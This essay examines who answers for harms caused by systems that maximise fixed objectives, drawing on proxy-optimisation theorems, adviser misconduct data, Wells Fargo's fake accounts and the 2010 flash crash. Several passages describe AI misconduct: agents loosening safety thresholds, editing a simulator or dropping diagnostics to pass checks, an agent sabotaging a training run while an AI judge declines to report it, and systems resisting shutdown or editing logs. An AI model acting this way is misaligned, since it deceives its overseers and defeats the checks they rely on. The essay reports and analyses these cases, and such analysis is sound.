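# Accountability for harms caused by objective-maximising algorithmic systems

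## Fixed objectives and the side effects they leave out

Trading programs, advertising systems, social media feeds and AI agents share a basic design. Someone picks a quantity, such as profit, clicks or minutes of viewing, and builds or trains software to make it as large as possible. Such software is often useful. But the chosen quantity leaves out many things people care about, and pushing that quantity high enough can damage them. For example, a news feed can become less accurate as it gains clicks.

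When a system pursuing a fixed objective causes damage that nobody asked for, somebody bears the loss, and it is rarely obvious who should answer for it. A broker or doctor who did the same damage might lose a licence, but software has none, and several organisations are usually involved: the developer, the deployer, and sometimes a data supplier or client. Lawyers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether this leaves harms that nobody has to answer for. Their disagreement depends partly on two technical questions, why a fixed objective produces such damage and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

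An **objective function** is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. For a navigation app, it is usually travel time. A **proxy** is a measurable stand-in for what people want, as exam marks are for learning. A **side effect** is a change that the system causes but its objective function does not count. If the navigation app sends a thousand drivers down a quiet street to save each of them two minutes, the noise on that street is a side effect. **Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a higher reward.

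Most of AI rests on what the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Russell adds that control theorists, statisticians and economists work the same way, with cost functions, loss functions and utilities respectively. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward r at each step, and training searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Consequences that are not reflected in any reward do not count at all, however soon they occur.

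### Rules, predictions and agents

Systems of this sort come in roughly three kinds, and the objective sits in a different place in each.

In the simplest case, a programmer writes a rule for what to do in each situation and the software follows it. Russell mentions insurance claims, tax calculations and the distribution of government benefits as areas where software applies logical rules. A rule like this may not maximise anything itself, but whoever wrote it had an objective and chose what to ignore.

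A predictive model learns from labelled examples, which are past cases with known outcomes, and predicts the outcome of a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay or a person will click. The prediction has no effect until other software acts on it, typically by sorting a list with the most likely clicks at the top, or by running an auction in which a bid counts for more when a click is more likely. The system therefore has two objectives, because training minimises the model's prediction errors while the ranking maximises predicted clicks. Making the model more accurate does not fix a bad ranking objective, and may well make the ranking better at finding clickbait.

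An agent selects its own actions, either by planning ahead or by learning from reward. The Go program AlphaGo searched through possible sequences of moves, and reinforcement learning systems already bid in advertising markets. Nobody writes down the individual actions in advance, and perhaps nobody has thought of them. This is much of the reason for building agents, but it also makes it harder to say afterwards what the designer should have foreseen.

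### Why omission leads to damage

A system often changes things that its objective does not mention. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge, Russell (2014) compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He explains that a system optimising a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

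Maximising an objective can reduce the variables it omits because they draw on the same limited resources as the variables it includes. A feed has a limited number of slots, and a reader has a limited number of minutes. A slot that holds a careful article could hold something that gets more clicks. Because the omitted variable has a weight of zero in the objective, the system will accept any loss of it for even a tiny gain in the score.

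Two forum posts question Russell's claim that such systems will often push omitted variables to extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts this as likely for a system that maximises something, but finds it less obvious for one that only has to keep its variables at plausible values, though it still counts one modest-sounding goal of that kind, minimising variance, as dangerous. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extremes are likely only where the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This objection seems right but incomplete. A system unsure of what lies at the extremes has a reason to avoid them, but only because its own score might suffer, so its caution protects the omitted variable only by luck. A feed that tests its rankings on millions of readers a day also has many chances to reduce its uncertainty.

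Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the informal claim into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a shared limit means that past some point, more of one requires less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the system a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and the system keeps increasing the proxy until it reaches its highest possible value.

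The first result is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little, use the room this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy does cover, and score higher, so the process would not have ended.

A floor may be tolerable, so this alone does not prove harm. The second and main result requires two more conditions. One is compactness, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain as meaning that a large enough push on the world in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee this property. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. When both hold, optimisation eventually takes the person's true utility below any given level, whichever incomplete proxy the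 person chose and whatever algorithm the system uses. Conversely, without compactness, there is some incomplete proxy and some path that avoid the guaranteed loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents the reader's finite attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy the system maximises. Utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Setting all four attributes to 5 would give a total utility of 20, while maximising the two measured attributes equally gives about 14 if the other two fall to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell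 tried every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting point each time, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the loss. These results come from a model and do not use data from any platform.

### A worked example

In a smaller example of the mechanism, a feed has ten units of effort to split between clicks, x, and accuracy, y, where y must be at least 0.1. Readers value both, with diminishing returns, so the true value is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. The system maximises only x.

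| Clicks x | Accuracy y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

The feed starts at (2, 8), with few clicks and high accuracy. Shifting effort to clicks raises true value at first, until it peaks at (5, 5). By (8, 2) true value is back where it started, but the system continues because clicks (x) are still rising. It ends at (9.9, 0.1). Anyone who judged the project by its first months would have seen clicks and true value rise together, which would have been decent evidence that clicks were a good proxy.

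As the theorem requires, the outcome depends on how low accuracy can fall. If accuracy could not fall below 3, the system would end at (7, 3) with a true value of 3.04, still above its starting value. If the floor were 0.01, the final true value would be about −2.3.

### When the harm does not follow

The result depends on assumptions that real systems break fairly often. One is that all resources are already in use. If the feed starts at (2, 3) with five units idle, the system can raise clicks to 7 without reducing accuracy, and true value rises from 1.79 to 3.04. Idle resources only delay the problem if the system keeps raising clicks, because once they are used up, any further units must come from accuracy.

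Some goods left out of the objective increase along with the proxy. If readers have learned which feed to trust and click more on accurate stories, a system that maximises clicks will supply accurate stories without being told to. The model excludes this case by assuming that the system can trade each attribute against the others. How closely a given proxy tracks an omitted good has to be measured, and the relationship can change as the system optimises harder. For example, accuracy and clicks may rise together across ordinary headlines but not among the few that get the most clicks.

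Weak optimisation also avoids the harm. A feed that stops anywhere between x = 2 and x = 8 leaves its readers better off than they were. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general version of this, called Goldilocks' Law. In the paper, a system is penalised for straying from a harmless baseline, and a parameter λ sets how hard it may optimise. Even when designers convey very little about what they want, some proxy and some value of λ do better than the baseline, provided that the harmless starting behaviours are not all equally good. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its earlier version during later training, or stop training early. The theorem shows that a good λ exists but not how to find it. In the worked example, a designer would need the true value curve to tell that x = 5 is the best place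 to stop and that going past 8 leaves readers worse off than at the start, and a designer who had that curve would hardly need the proxy.

The remaining option is to add constraints. If a rule requires accuracy of at least 5, the system that maximises clicks selects (5, 5), the best point available. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, recommend this approach in general. They argue that no single number can sum up what different people value, and that designers should imitate the legal system, which sets prohibitions and responds quickly to violations. Their memo presents an argument but no experiments. They concede that boundaries work less well when too many actors push against them, and that a very simple objective is enough for a robot vacuum cleaner.

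### Naming and pricing a side effect

A designer can add the side effect to the objective, with a penalty for causing it or a reward for avoiding it, but the worked example shows that this is hard to do well. Suppose the feed receives a fixed reward p for each unit of accuracy, so that the system maximises x + py. Since y is 10 − x, this equals 10p + (1 − p)x. The system still puts everything it can into clicks if p is below 1, and everything it can into accuracy if p is above 1. No fixed reward makes it settle at a sensible mixture.

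A reward with diminishing returns does better. If the system maximises x + w ln y, it settles where y equals w, so a weight of 5 gives the ideal split. A weight of 1 gives (9, 1), with a true value of 2.20, which is worse than the starting point. The operator of a feed with that weight could still truthfully tell the public that its objective rewards accuracy. Someone therefore has to know that accuracy matters, find a way to measure it and choose a weight that is roughly right. With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight, but someone still has to decide what to constrain and set the limit.

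Terms added to an objective can also cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that earns a large reward M at its goal but must commit to a very long unrewarded stretch to get there. The designer adds a reward of M/20 for reaching a useful stepping stone. Because the designer has slightly confused a means of reaching the goal with the goal itself, the system now does best, on average, by staying on the stepping stone permanently instead of pursuing the goal.

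Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure for a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its objective penalises outages and rewards passing regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator to keep passing the simulations, which defeats the safety measure the designers had included in the objective. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually patch such a failure once someone has identified it. However, there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

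Marklund and colleagues try to put a number on "too many". Their theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information a designer must convey for a fixed objective to be safe in the hands of a very capable system. This minimum is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. The other is 1 divided by the chance that the system can bring about the most attainable outcome, because a designer who describes one safe outcome needs others in reserve in case the system cannot reach it. The size of the minimum depends entirely on the inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 for optimising an arbitrary goal and a one-in-a-million chance for the most attainable outcome, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or some 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily provide. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by arguing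 that a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem also assumes that the system can infer nothing about one outcome from learning about another. They relax this assumption for groups of similar outcomes and argue that the figure stays huge, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. Their argument is a serious one about systems far more capable than a news feed, but it is weaker evidence about news feeds themselves.

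A designer could try to avoid listing every side effect by telling the system to change nothing that the objective does not mention. This works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility if every omitted attribute stays constant. They admit that this is hard to require when the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Earlier researchers proposed penalising any large departure from how the world would have been without the system. That removes the need to name each side effect, but someone must still decide how to measure a departure and how heavily to weigh it.

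### Accountability, liability and deterrence

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more hopeful about objectives that people revise over time. At each review, the person directs the system towards whichever attributes matter most then. In the worked example, this means maximising clicks at (2, 8), where an extra unit of clicks is worth four times as much as an extra unit of accuracy, and stopping at (5, 5), where the two are worth the same. The method requires that the system not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with the revision. It also requires a person who keeps checking for problems and will accept a lower score when they find one. Three terms describe what might motivate a person or a company to do that.

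**Accountability** is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union. The forum may be a court, a parliament, a professional association or a journalist, and the consequences range from a fine to the collapse of a public reputation. Scholars have argued over whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, even if they are never imposed, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. On this view, a company that publishes how its ranking works has been transparent, but publishing alone does not hold it to account.

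**Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. It overlaps with accountability, but a company can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything, and a minister can resign over a scandal without paying anything. For a company that runs an objective-maximising system, liability works somewhat like the weight w in the example, because it attaches a cost to a side effect that the company could otherwise ignore. However, the company bears this cost, and the software's objective does not change.

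**Deterrence** is restraint that comes from expecting a consequence. Accountability mostly happens after the event, but Bovens notes that it is also about prevention and anticipation. Through deterrence, a judgement that may come next year affects a decision today. For someone who thinks only of money, the expected cost is the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it, so a $1 million fine with a 1% chance of enforcement matters about as much as a certain bill of $10,000. That cost is not part of what a click-maximising feed optimises, so the feed ranks stories in the same order whether or not a court is likely to fine its owner, until the owner changes the objective or the system.

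## What a professional can lose and an algorithm cannot

A regulator may fine a stockbroker or bar her from the industry if she moves a client's savings into an unsuitable fund because it pays a high commission. Her employer may fire her, and other firms may refuse to hire her. The client may sue, and if she lied to make the sale, a prosecutor may charge her with fraud. Doctors and lawyers face similar risks. A medical board can revoke a doctor's licence, a court can disbar a lawyer, and either can lose a malpractice suit. Insurance often covers the damages, but it does not restore a licence or a reputation, which are usually worth far more than any fine to someone who spent ten years qualifying.

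### The deterrence condition

Since Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment, economists have treated the decision to break a rule as a comparison between a gain and an expected loss. Someone who cares only about money refrains when

G < p × (F + E + R)

where G is the gain, p is the chance of detection and punishment, F is the fine, E is lost future earnings and R is the money value of a lost reputation.

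Suppose a dishonest sale would earn the broker 20,000, with a 10% chance of detection and a fine of 10,000 if she is caught. Losing her licence would cost her another 300,000, because she earns 30,000 a year more as a broker than she could elsewhere and has ten years left to work. Ignoring any damage to her reputation, her expected loss is 10% of 310,000, or 31,000, so she refrains. The fine alone would not stop her, because its expected cost is only 1,000. The same rules would not stop a broker one year from retirement, who has only 30,000 of earnings to lose and therefore an expected loss of 4,000.

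The formula leaves out conscience, and many brokers would never consider the sale whatever the odds, but it helps show what software lacks. A program that recommends whichever fund has the highest expected commission compares the 20,000 with the commission on the next best fund. It does not factor in F, E or R, just as the news feed's ranking did not factor in a possible fine.

A developer can add the missing penalty to the program's objective. If a sale of this kind lowers the program's score by 31,000, the program will recommend something else, just as the broker would. But if the regulator doubles its inspections, the penalty stays at 31,000 until somebody changes it.

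A reinforcement learning system could in principle learn the term from experience if its operator deducted real fines from its reward, but enforcement takes years. With one step a day and a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 310,000 that arrives after 1,000 days counts for about 13 today. A person who discounts the future at 5% a year would value the same loss at about 271,000. A discount factor closer to 1 would narrow the difference, but the system would still need to incur many fines to learn what causes them.

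### Accountability asymmetry

Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) calls this mismatch **accountability asymmetry** in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. The consequences of a bad decision fall on the people and institutions around an AI system, while the component that selected the action bears none. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his August 2026 preprint draws mostly on scientific computing. He takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious, and he expects many of them to outperform many people.

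His main example is an AI agent assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent can change the settings and resubmit the run. It might get the run to finish by loosening the tolerance at which the solver accepts an answer, or by dropping a diagnostic that would reveal a physical error. Either change completes the task and hides evidence the scientists need. A human scientist could do the same, but she would know that she might be held responsible. When the agent does it, people investigate afterwards and change the agent or its permissions, but that later response gave the agent no reason to leave the tolerance alone.

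DeBardeleben objects that people offer different remedies as if they served the same purpose, and he distinguishes four. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and structural trust is his term for confidence based on the set-up around a model.

| Mechanism | Acts on | Useful for | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model's behaviour | Steering its outputs and its use of tools | Gives the model no stake in the outcome |
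| Accountability | A human actor | Making a person's future depend on present decisions | Does not carry over to software that has no such stakes |
| Liability | The deployer or vendor | Giving organisations a reason to prevent and repair harm | Reaches the model only through decisions about deployment |
| Structural trust | The operating set-up | Limiting authority and keeping actions reviewable and reversible | Does not make the model a responsible actor |

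DeBardeleben argues that predicting a consequence is different from bearing it, so a system that can foresee the results of its actions will not necessarily be more careful. If the reward for finishing is strong enough, the simulation agent may correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a modelling problem and choose it anyway. Better prediction does prevent many ordinary accidents, but with a bad objective it also helps the system find neater shortcuts, including some whose harms appear later.

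He treats retraining in a similar way. A sanction works on a person by changing her future, and she knows this before she acts. Retraining a model, restricting its tools or shutting it down changes a piece of equipment. He calls this engineering feedback and doesn't count it as accountability.

That distinction is less sharp than DeBardeleben makes it. Training that penalises an action makes the model less likely to repeat it, which is roughly what a fine is supposed to do to a person. The difference is clearest with actions that nobody has penalised yet. A scientist who has never seen a colleague disciplined for hiding a diagnostic can still work out that it would end badly for her. A model may work out equally well that its operators would object, but this affects its choice only if training has made it do so. Training generalises somewhat to new cases, so a well-trained model may not hide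 the diagnostic either. DeBardeleben would call that good alignment, and he wants something in place for when it fails.

The law holds companies liable for the autopilots and medical devices they make and use, so nobody tries to hold the devices themselves to account. DeBardeleben thinks the objection that liability already provides accountability is partly right, and says his argument depends on it. But he argues that a company pays after the failure, and something has to stop the agent from submitting the bad run before then. Liability does that only if it leads the company to install controls, and a company might decide that the fines would cost less.

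He recommends dividing the work among separate components. One process proposes a change, and a critic examines it and the evidence for it. A gate holds sensitive actions for further approval, and another component carries them out in a confined workspace. Later an auditor checks the record for slow drift, such as permissions that keep widening. He admits that this closely resembles ordinary operations safety, and that it fails when the reviewers share the proposer's blind spots. He cites simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

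This idea is much older. A slide said to come from a 1979 IBM presentation states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The slide's origin is poorly documented. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, who quotes it in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, cites only a Twitter post by MIT's computer science laboratory that shows the words on a sheet of paper. DeBardeleben's conclusion is milder than the slide's. He wants more controls on systems that can change more and whose changes are harder to undo, so a program that only summarises logs needs very few.

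### What happens to financial advisers who offend

DeBardeleben's preprint relies on the claim that the prospect of a sanction steadies people's decisions before anything goes wrong, but it contains no data on people. He grants that this pressure is often weak. American financial advisers are a good group for studying how weak it is, because their disciplinary records are public.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) tracks all of the roughly 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It counts as misconduct six of the 23 types of disclosure recorded by FINRA, which regulates advisers, including criminal and regulatory findings and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. In a typical year 0.60% of advisers received a misconduct disclosure, and 7.28% had at least one on their record. The median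 settlement was $40,000.

Employers reacted strongly to misconduct. Of advisers with a misconduct disclosure, 48% left their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers, and the chance of leaving rose with the size of the settlement. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of leavers with no recent misconduct. Altogether, 52% of offenders stayed at their firm, 21% moved to another and 27% left the industry, which about 9% of advisers do every year. FINRA suspended or barred roughly 700 of more than 640,000 advisers in 2015.

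The offenders who moved went to firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less than the firms that hired others who had left the same employer. Their new employers also tended to have more staff with misconduct records and to be more lenient about new offences. Egan and colleagues suggest that such firms survive because some customers don't know the records exist or can't interpret them.

These figures change the calculation for the broker in the example, whose 300,000 in lost earnings assumed that detection would end her career. Suppose instead that detection adds 18 percentage points to her chance of leaving the industry, and that she has a 21% chance of moving to a firm that pays 15,000 a year less for the remaining ten years. Her expected loss of earnings is then 54,000 plus 31,500, or 85,500. With the fine and a 10% chance of detection, the total deterrent is 9,550, less than half of her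 20,000 gain, so she makes the sale. This rough estimate mixes real rates with invented amounts, but it shows how much of the deterrent depends on other firms refusing to hire her.

Many advisers offend again. Of those with a record, 27% had more than one misconduct disclosure, though the paper's abstract puts this at about a third. If misconduct were randomly distributed among advisers, the share would be about 2%. Punishment also depends on more than the offence. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports that 55% of women and 46% of men lost their jobs after misconduct, although the women's misconduct, if anything, cost their firms less on average.

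These findings don't show that sanctions fail to deter, because the data record misconduct that came to light but don't identify advisers who were tempted and held back. Egan and colleagues found that advisers with more professional qualifications were slightly less likely to offend, and suggest that these advisers may have more to lose. That fits the deterrence condition, but so do other explanations, such as more careful people taking more exams. The study does rule out the simple picture in which a professional who cheats a client loses her livelihood.

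### Wells Fargo and the fear of dismissal

Fear of losing a job can also cause harm. From 2002 to 2016, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts and issued debit and credit cards that customers had not asked for. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. The bank admitted that its sales goals and pressure from managers had led thousands of employees to break the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Wells Fargo (2017) had earlier counted 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts, about 190,000 of which had incurred fees. Lawyers for former executives have criticised the method used to estimate that total.

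The bank's main measure was the number of products per household, and its slogan was "Eight is Great". The fullest account of how this affected staff comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and brought charges against five former executives in 2020. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* is a list of allegations, though much of it rests on sworn testimony and internal documents. Employees under investigation consistently told the bank's investigators that they had cheated because they feared being dismissed for missing their goals. The fear was realistic, since the bank dismissed about 8,520 people over sales performance between 2011 and the third quarter of 2016. It fired 5,300 for sales misconduct over five years.

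The deterrence condition explains why the threat of dismissal encouraged cheating. An employee who could not meet the goal honestly faced dismissal either for missing it or for cheating, so the choice depended on which was more likely to lead to dismissal. The bank's head of investigations testified that a manager was almost certain to notice a missed goal and that the chance of catching an unauthorised account was very small. For a period from July 2014, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of moving customers' money to make new accounts look active. Through its monitoring, the bank referred an average of three of them a month, or one in 10,000, for investigation. Colleagues and customers could also report cheating, but if the odds were anything like these, employees with more reason to keep their jobs had more reason to cheat.

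Staff also complained, which an optimising program would not do unless someone had built it in. Calls to the bank's ethics line rose every year from 2006 to 2014. Employees also wrote to senior executives, and one warned in 2012 that management had raised the goals to a "must cheat to achieve" level. Senior managers had the information they needed as early as 2004, when an internal report recommended that the bank stop threatening to dismiss people who missed their goals, but they did not abolish the goals until 2016.

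The executives' penalties varied widely. John Stumpf, the chief executive, paid $17.5 million and accepted a ban from banking. He also forfeited $41 million in share awards and returned $28 million in pay, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-Wells Fargo leaders face $59 million in fines over scandals*. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison to deter other executives, but Banking Dive reported that the judge gave her three years of probation, with six months of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine. It also reported that nobody else at the bank had faced criminal charges. The OCC had separately fined her $17 million and banned her from the industry, according to Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role*.

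Executives who fought the charges did better, and the bank's insurance paid the lawyers. The OCC (2025) settled with two former auditors for $100,000 and $50,000, after ordering them to pay a combined $8.5 million. In January 2025 it had also ordered Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch network's risk officer, to pay $10 million and leave banking permanently. *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order* (regreport.info, 2025) reports that a new order replaced that one in November. She now pays nothing and may work at a bank again if she shows the bank's head a copy of the new order, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Russ Anderson denies the OCC's allegations and says that 5,300 dismissals across 6,000 branches was not a large number.

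### Pay that depends on one measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in a 1991 paper on jobs that involve several tasks. An employer can measure some of the tasks well and others badly or not at all. If the tasks compete for the employee's time and only the measured ones earn a bonus, the employee gives up bonus pay by spending time on the others.

A small version of their model shows how strong the effect can be. A banker spends s hours selling and c hours checking that customers want what they are buying. She likes to keep busy, but working more or less than eight hours is as bad for her as losing ½(s + c − 8)² in pay. On a fixed salary, she works eight hours and divides them as her manager asks, say four and four. Now the bank adds a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of sales. She works ten hours, because beyond that the burden of working longer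 would outweigh the extra bonus, and she spends all ten selling. If the bank's long-run gain is s × c, because sales and consent are each worthless without the other, it falls from 16 to 0 even though she works two hours longer.

The bank could use bonuses to get both tasks done only if it paid the same for an extra hour of each, which it cannot do when it cannot measure one of them. The feed in the previous section had the same problem, because any fixed reward made it pursue only clicks or only accuracy. Holmström and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this type pays a flat salary and no bonus, however accurately the employer can measure the other task. Wells Fargo's computers tracked sales in real time but did not require evidence that a customer had consented. The bank dropped its sales goals in October 2016.

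This remedy depends on the fact that most people will do a reasonable job for a salary. Holmström and Milgrom include this in their model by assuming that some amount of work is pleasant. A program whose only objective is sales has no equivalent, and if its owner sets the weight on sales to zero, every action scores the same.

### Giving a system something to lose

DeBardeleben points out that most deployed AI systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, though he accepts that developers could in principle give them a stake in the outcome. A language model often keeps no memory between calls unless developers add it, so it is unclear what entity a penalty would deter. A future system might value its continued operation or its reputation, and the threat of a shutdown could then deter it much as the threat of losing a licence deters a broker. Proposals to give AI systems legal personality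 and assets rely partly on the same idea.

His stronger reply is that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown, or hide its defects to keep its authority. Deterrence would then require sanctions that reliably reach the system without giving it a new reason to evade control, which he calls a demanding condition.

A larger penalty raises the value of concealment in the same proportion. With 310,000 at stake, the broker gains 15,500 by halving her chance of detection from 10% to 5%, compared with 500 if she stands to lose only the 10,000 fine. An agent that can edit its own logs may find concealment easy. Wells Fargo's employees had jobs to lose, and some of them changed customers' phone numbers and addresses in the bank's records so that nobody could reach the customers to ask about the new accounts.

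## Selling programs and market crashes in 2010 and 2022

A fund with several billion dollars' worth of shares to sell cannot sell them all at once, because too few buyers are waiting at the current price. Brokers used to spread such sales over hours by hand. Today **execution algorithms**, programs that split a large order into many small ones, do much of this work. In 2010 a fund's settings made a program sell very fast in a volatile market, and in 2022 a bank trader gave another program an order thousands of times too large.

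### The sale of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This "flash crash" briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. The commissions themselves expressed no view on its findings.

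Investors were already worried about Greek government debt that day. The sale took place in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The buy orders waiting in that market had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The staff did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company chose to use an execution algorithm rather than hire a broker to manage the sale or enter the orders by hand. According to the CFTC, an investor can set up such an algorithm with only a few clicks on a drop-down menu, choosing, for example, the time allowed and the largest share of trading volume the order may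 take up.

The company's program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", and finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

### How trading volume sped up the selling

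Under the 9% rule, the program sold faster when others traded more. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If 60,000 changed hands, it would try to sell 5,400. The whole order would take about 42 minutes at the first pace and about 14 at the second.

This is a sensible rule as long as heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers. But much of the trading on 6 May came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and avoid holding much for long. CFTC and SEC staff reconstructed what happened next:

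1. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries probably bought the first contracts that the program sold. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those four minutes, mostly buying and reselling.
3. Because volume had risen, the program sent its orders faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones. The price fell by about 3%.
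4. With few other buyers around, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.
5. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the buy orders still waiting were worth just $58 million.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not complete trades. More buyers appeared, and the price began to recover. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising.

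A simple model shows when a loop like this grows without limit. Suppose that other people trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and that each contract the program sells adds m contracts to trading volume, counting the first sale and every resale. If the program sells s contracts in a minute, total volume is B + ms, and the program sells 9% of that in the next minute. If 0.09m is less than 1, its sales settle at 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09m) contracts a minute.

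| Contracts traded per contract sold (m) | Program's sales per minute, with B = 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no resale) | about 1,980 |
| 5 | about 3,270 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | keep rising until the order is finished |

So a little reselling does little harm, but the effect grows very quickly as m approaches 11. A program told to sell 1,800 contracts every minute would not have this problem, because its pace would not depend on volume.

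The feedback loop was probably weaker than the 9% rule implies. The brokerage Themis Trading calculated from the official figures that about 424,000 contracts changed hands in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. Nine percent of that is about 38,000, but the program sold only about 35,000 in the whole 13 minutes before the pause. The rule's one-minute delay explains part of the difference, but the program also seems to have fallen behind its target.

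### What the instruction left out

The program used trading volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb a sale. The staff concluded that this proxy fails when prices are swinging, because high volume does not reliably mean that there are enough buyers. The instruction did not account for the price, the time the sale should take, the number of buy orders waiting or any effect on other investors. The program worked as configured, and another available setting, such as a minimum price, might have prevented much of the damage.

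A human trader might have noticed that the price had dropped 3% in four minutes without any obvious news and that buy orders were disappearing, and could have stopped for ten minutes to find out why. The company's earlier five-hour sale suggests that its staff knew how to sell slowly, though by 2:32 p.m. on 6 May less than an hour and a half of share trading was left.

Human judgement did not always help that afternoon. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could decide whether to continue. Those people had to work out whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. In a few shares the only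 offers left were placeholders at absurd prices that nobody had expected to trade on, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

### The dispute over causes

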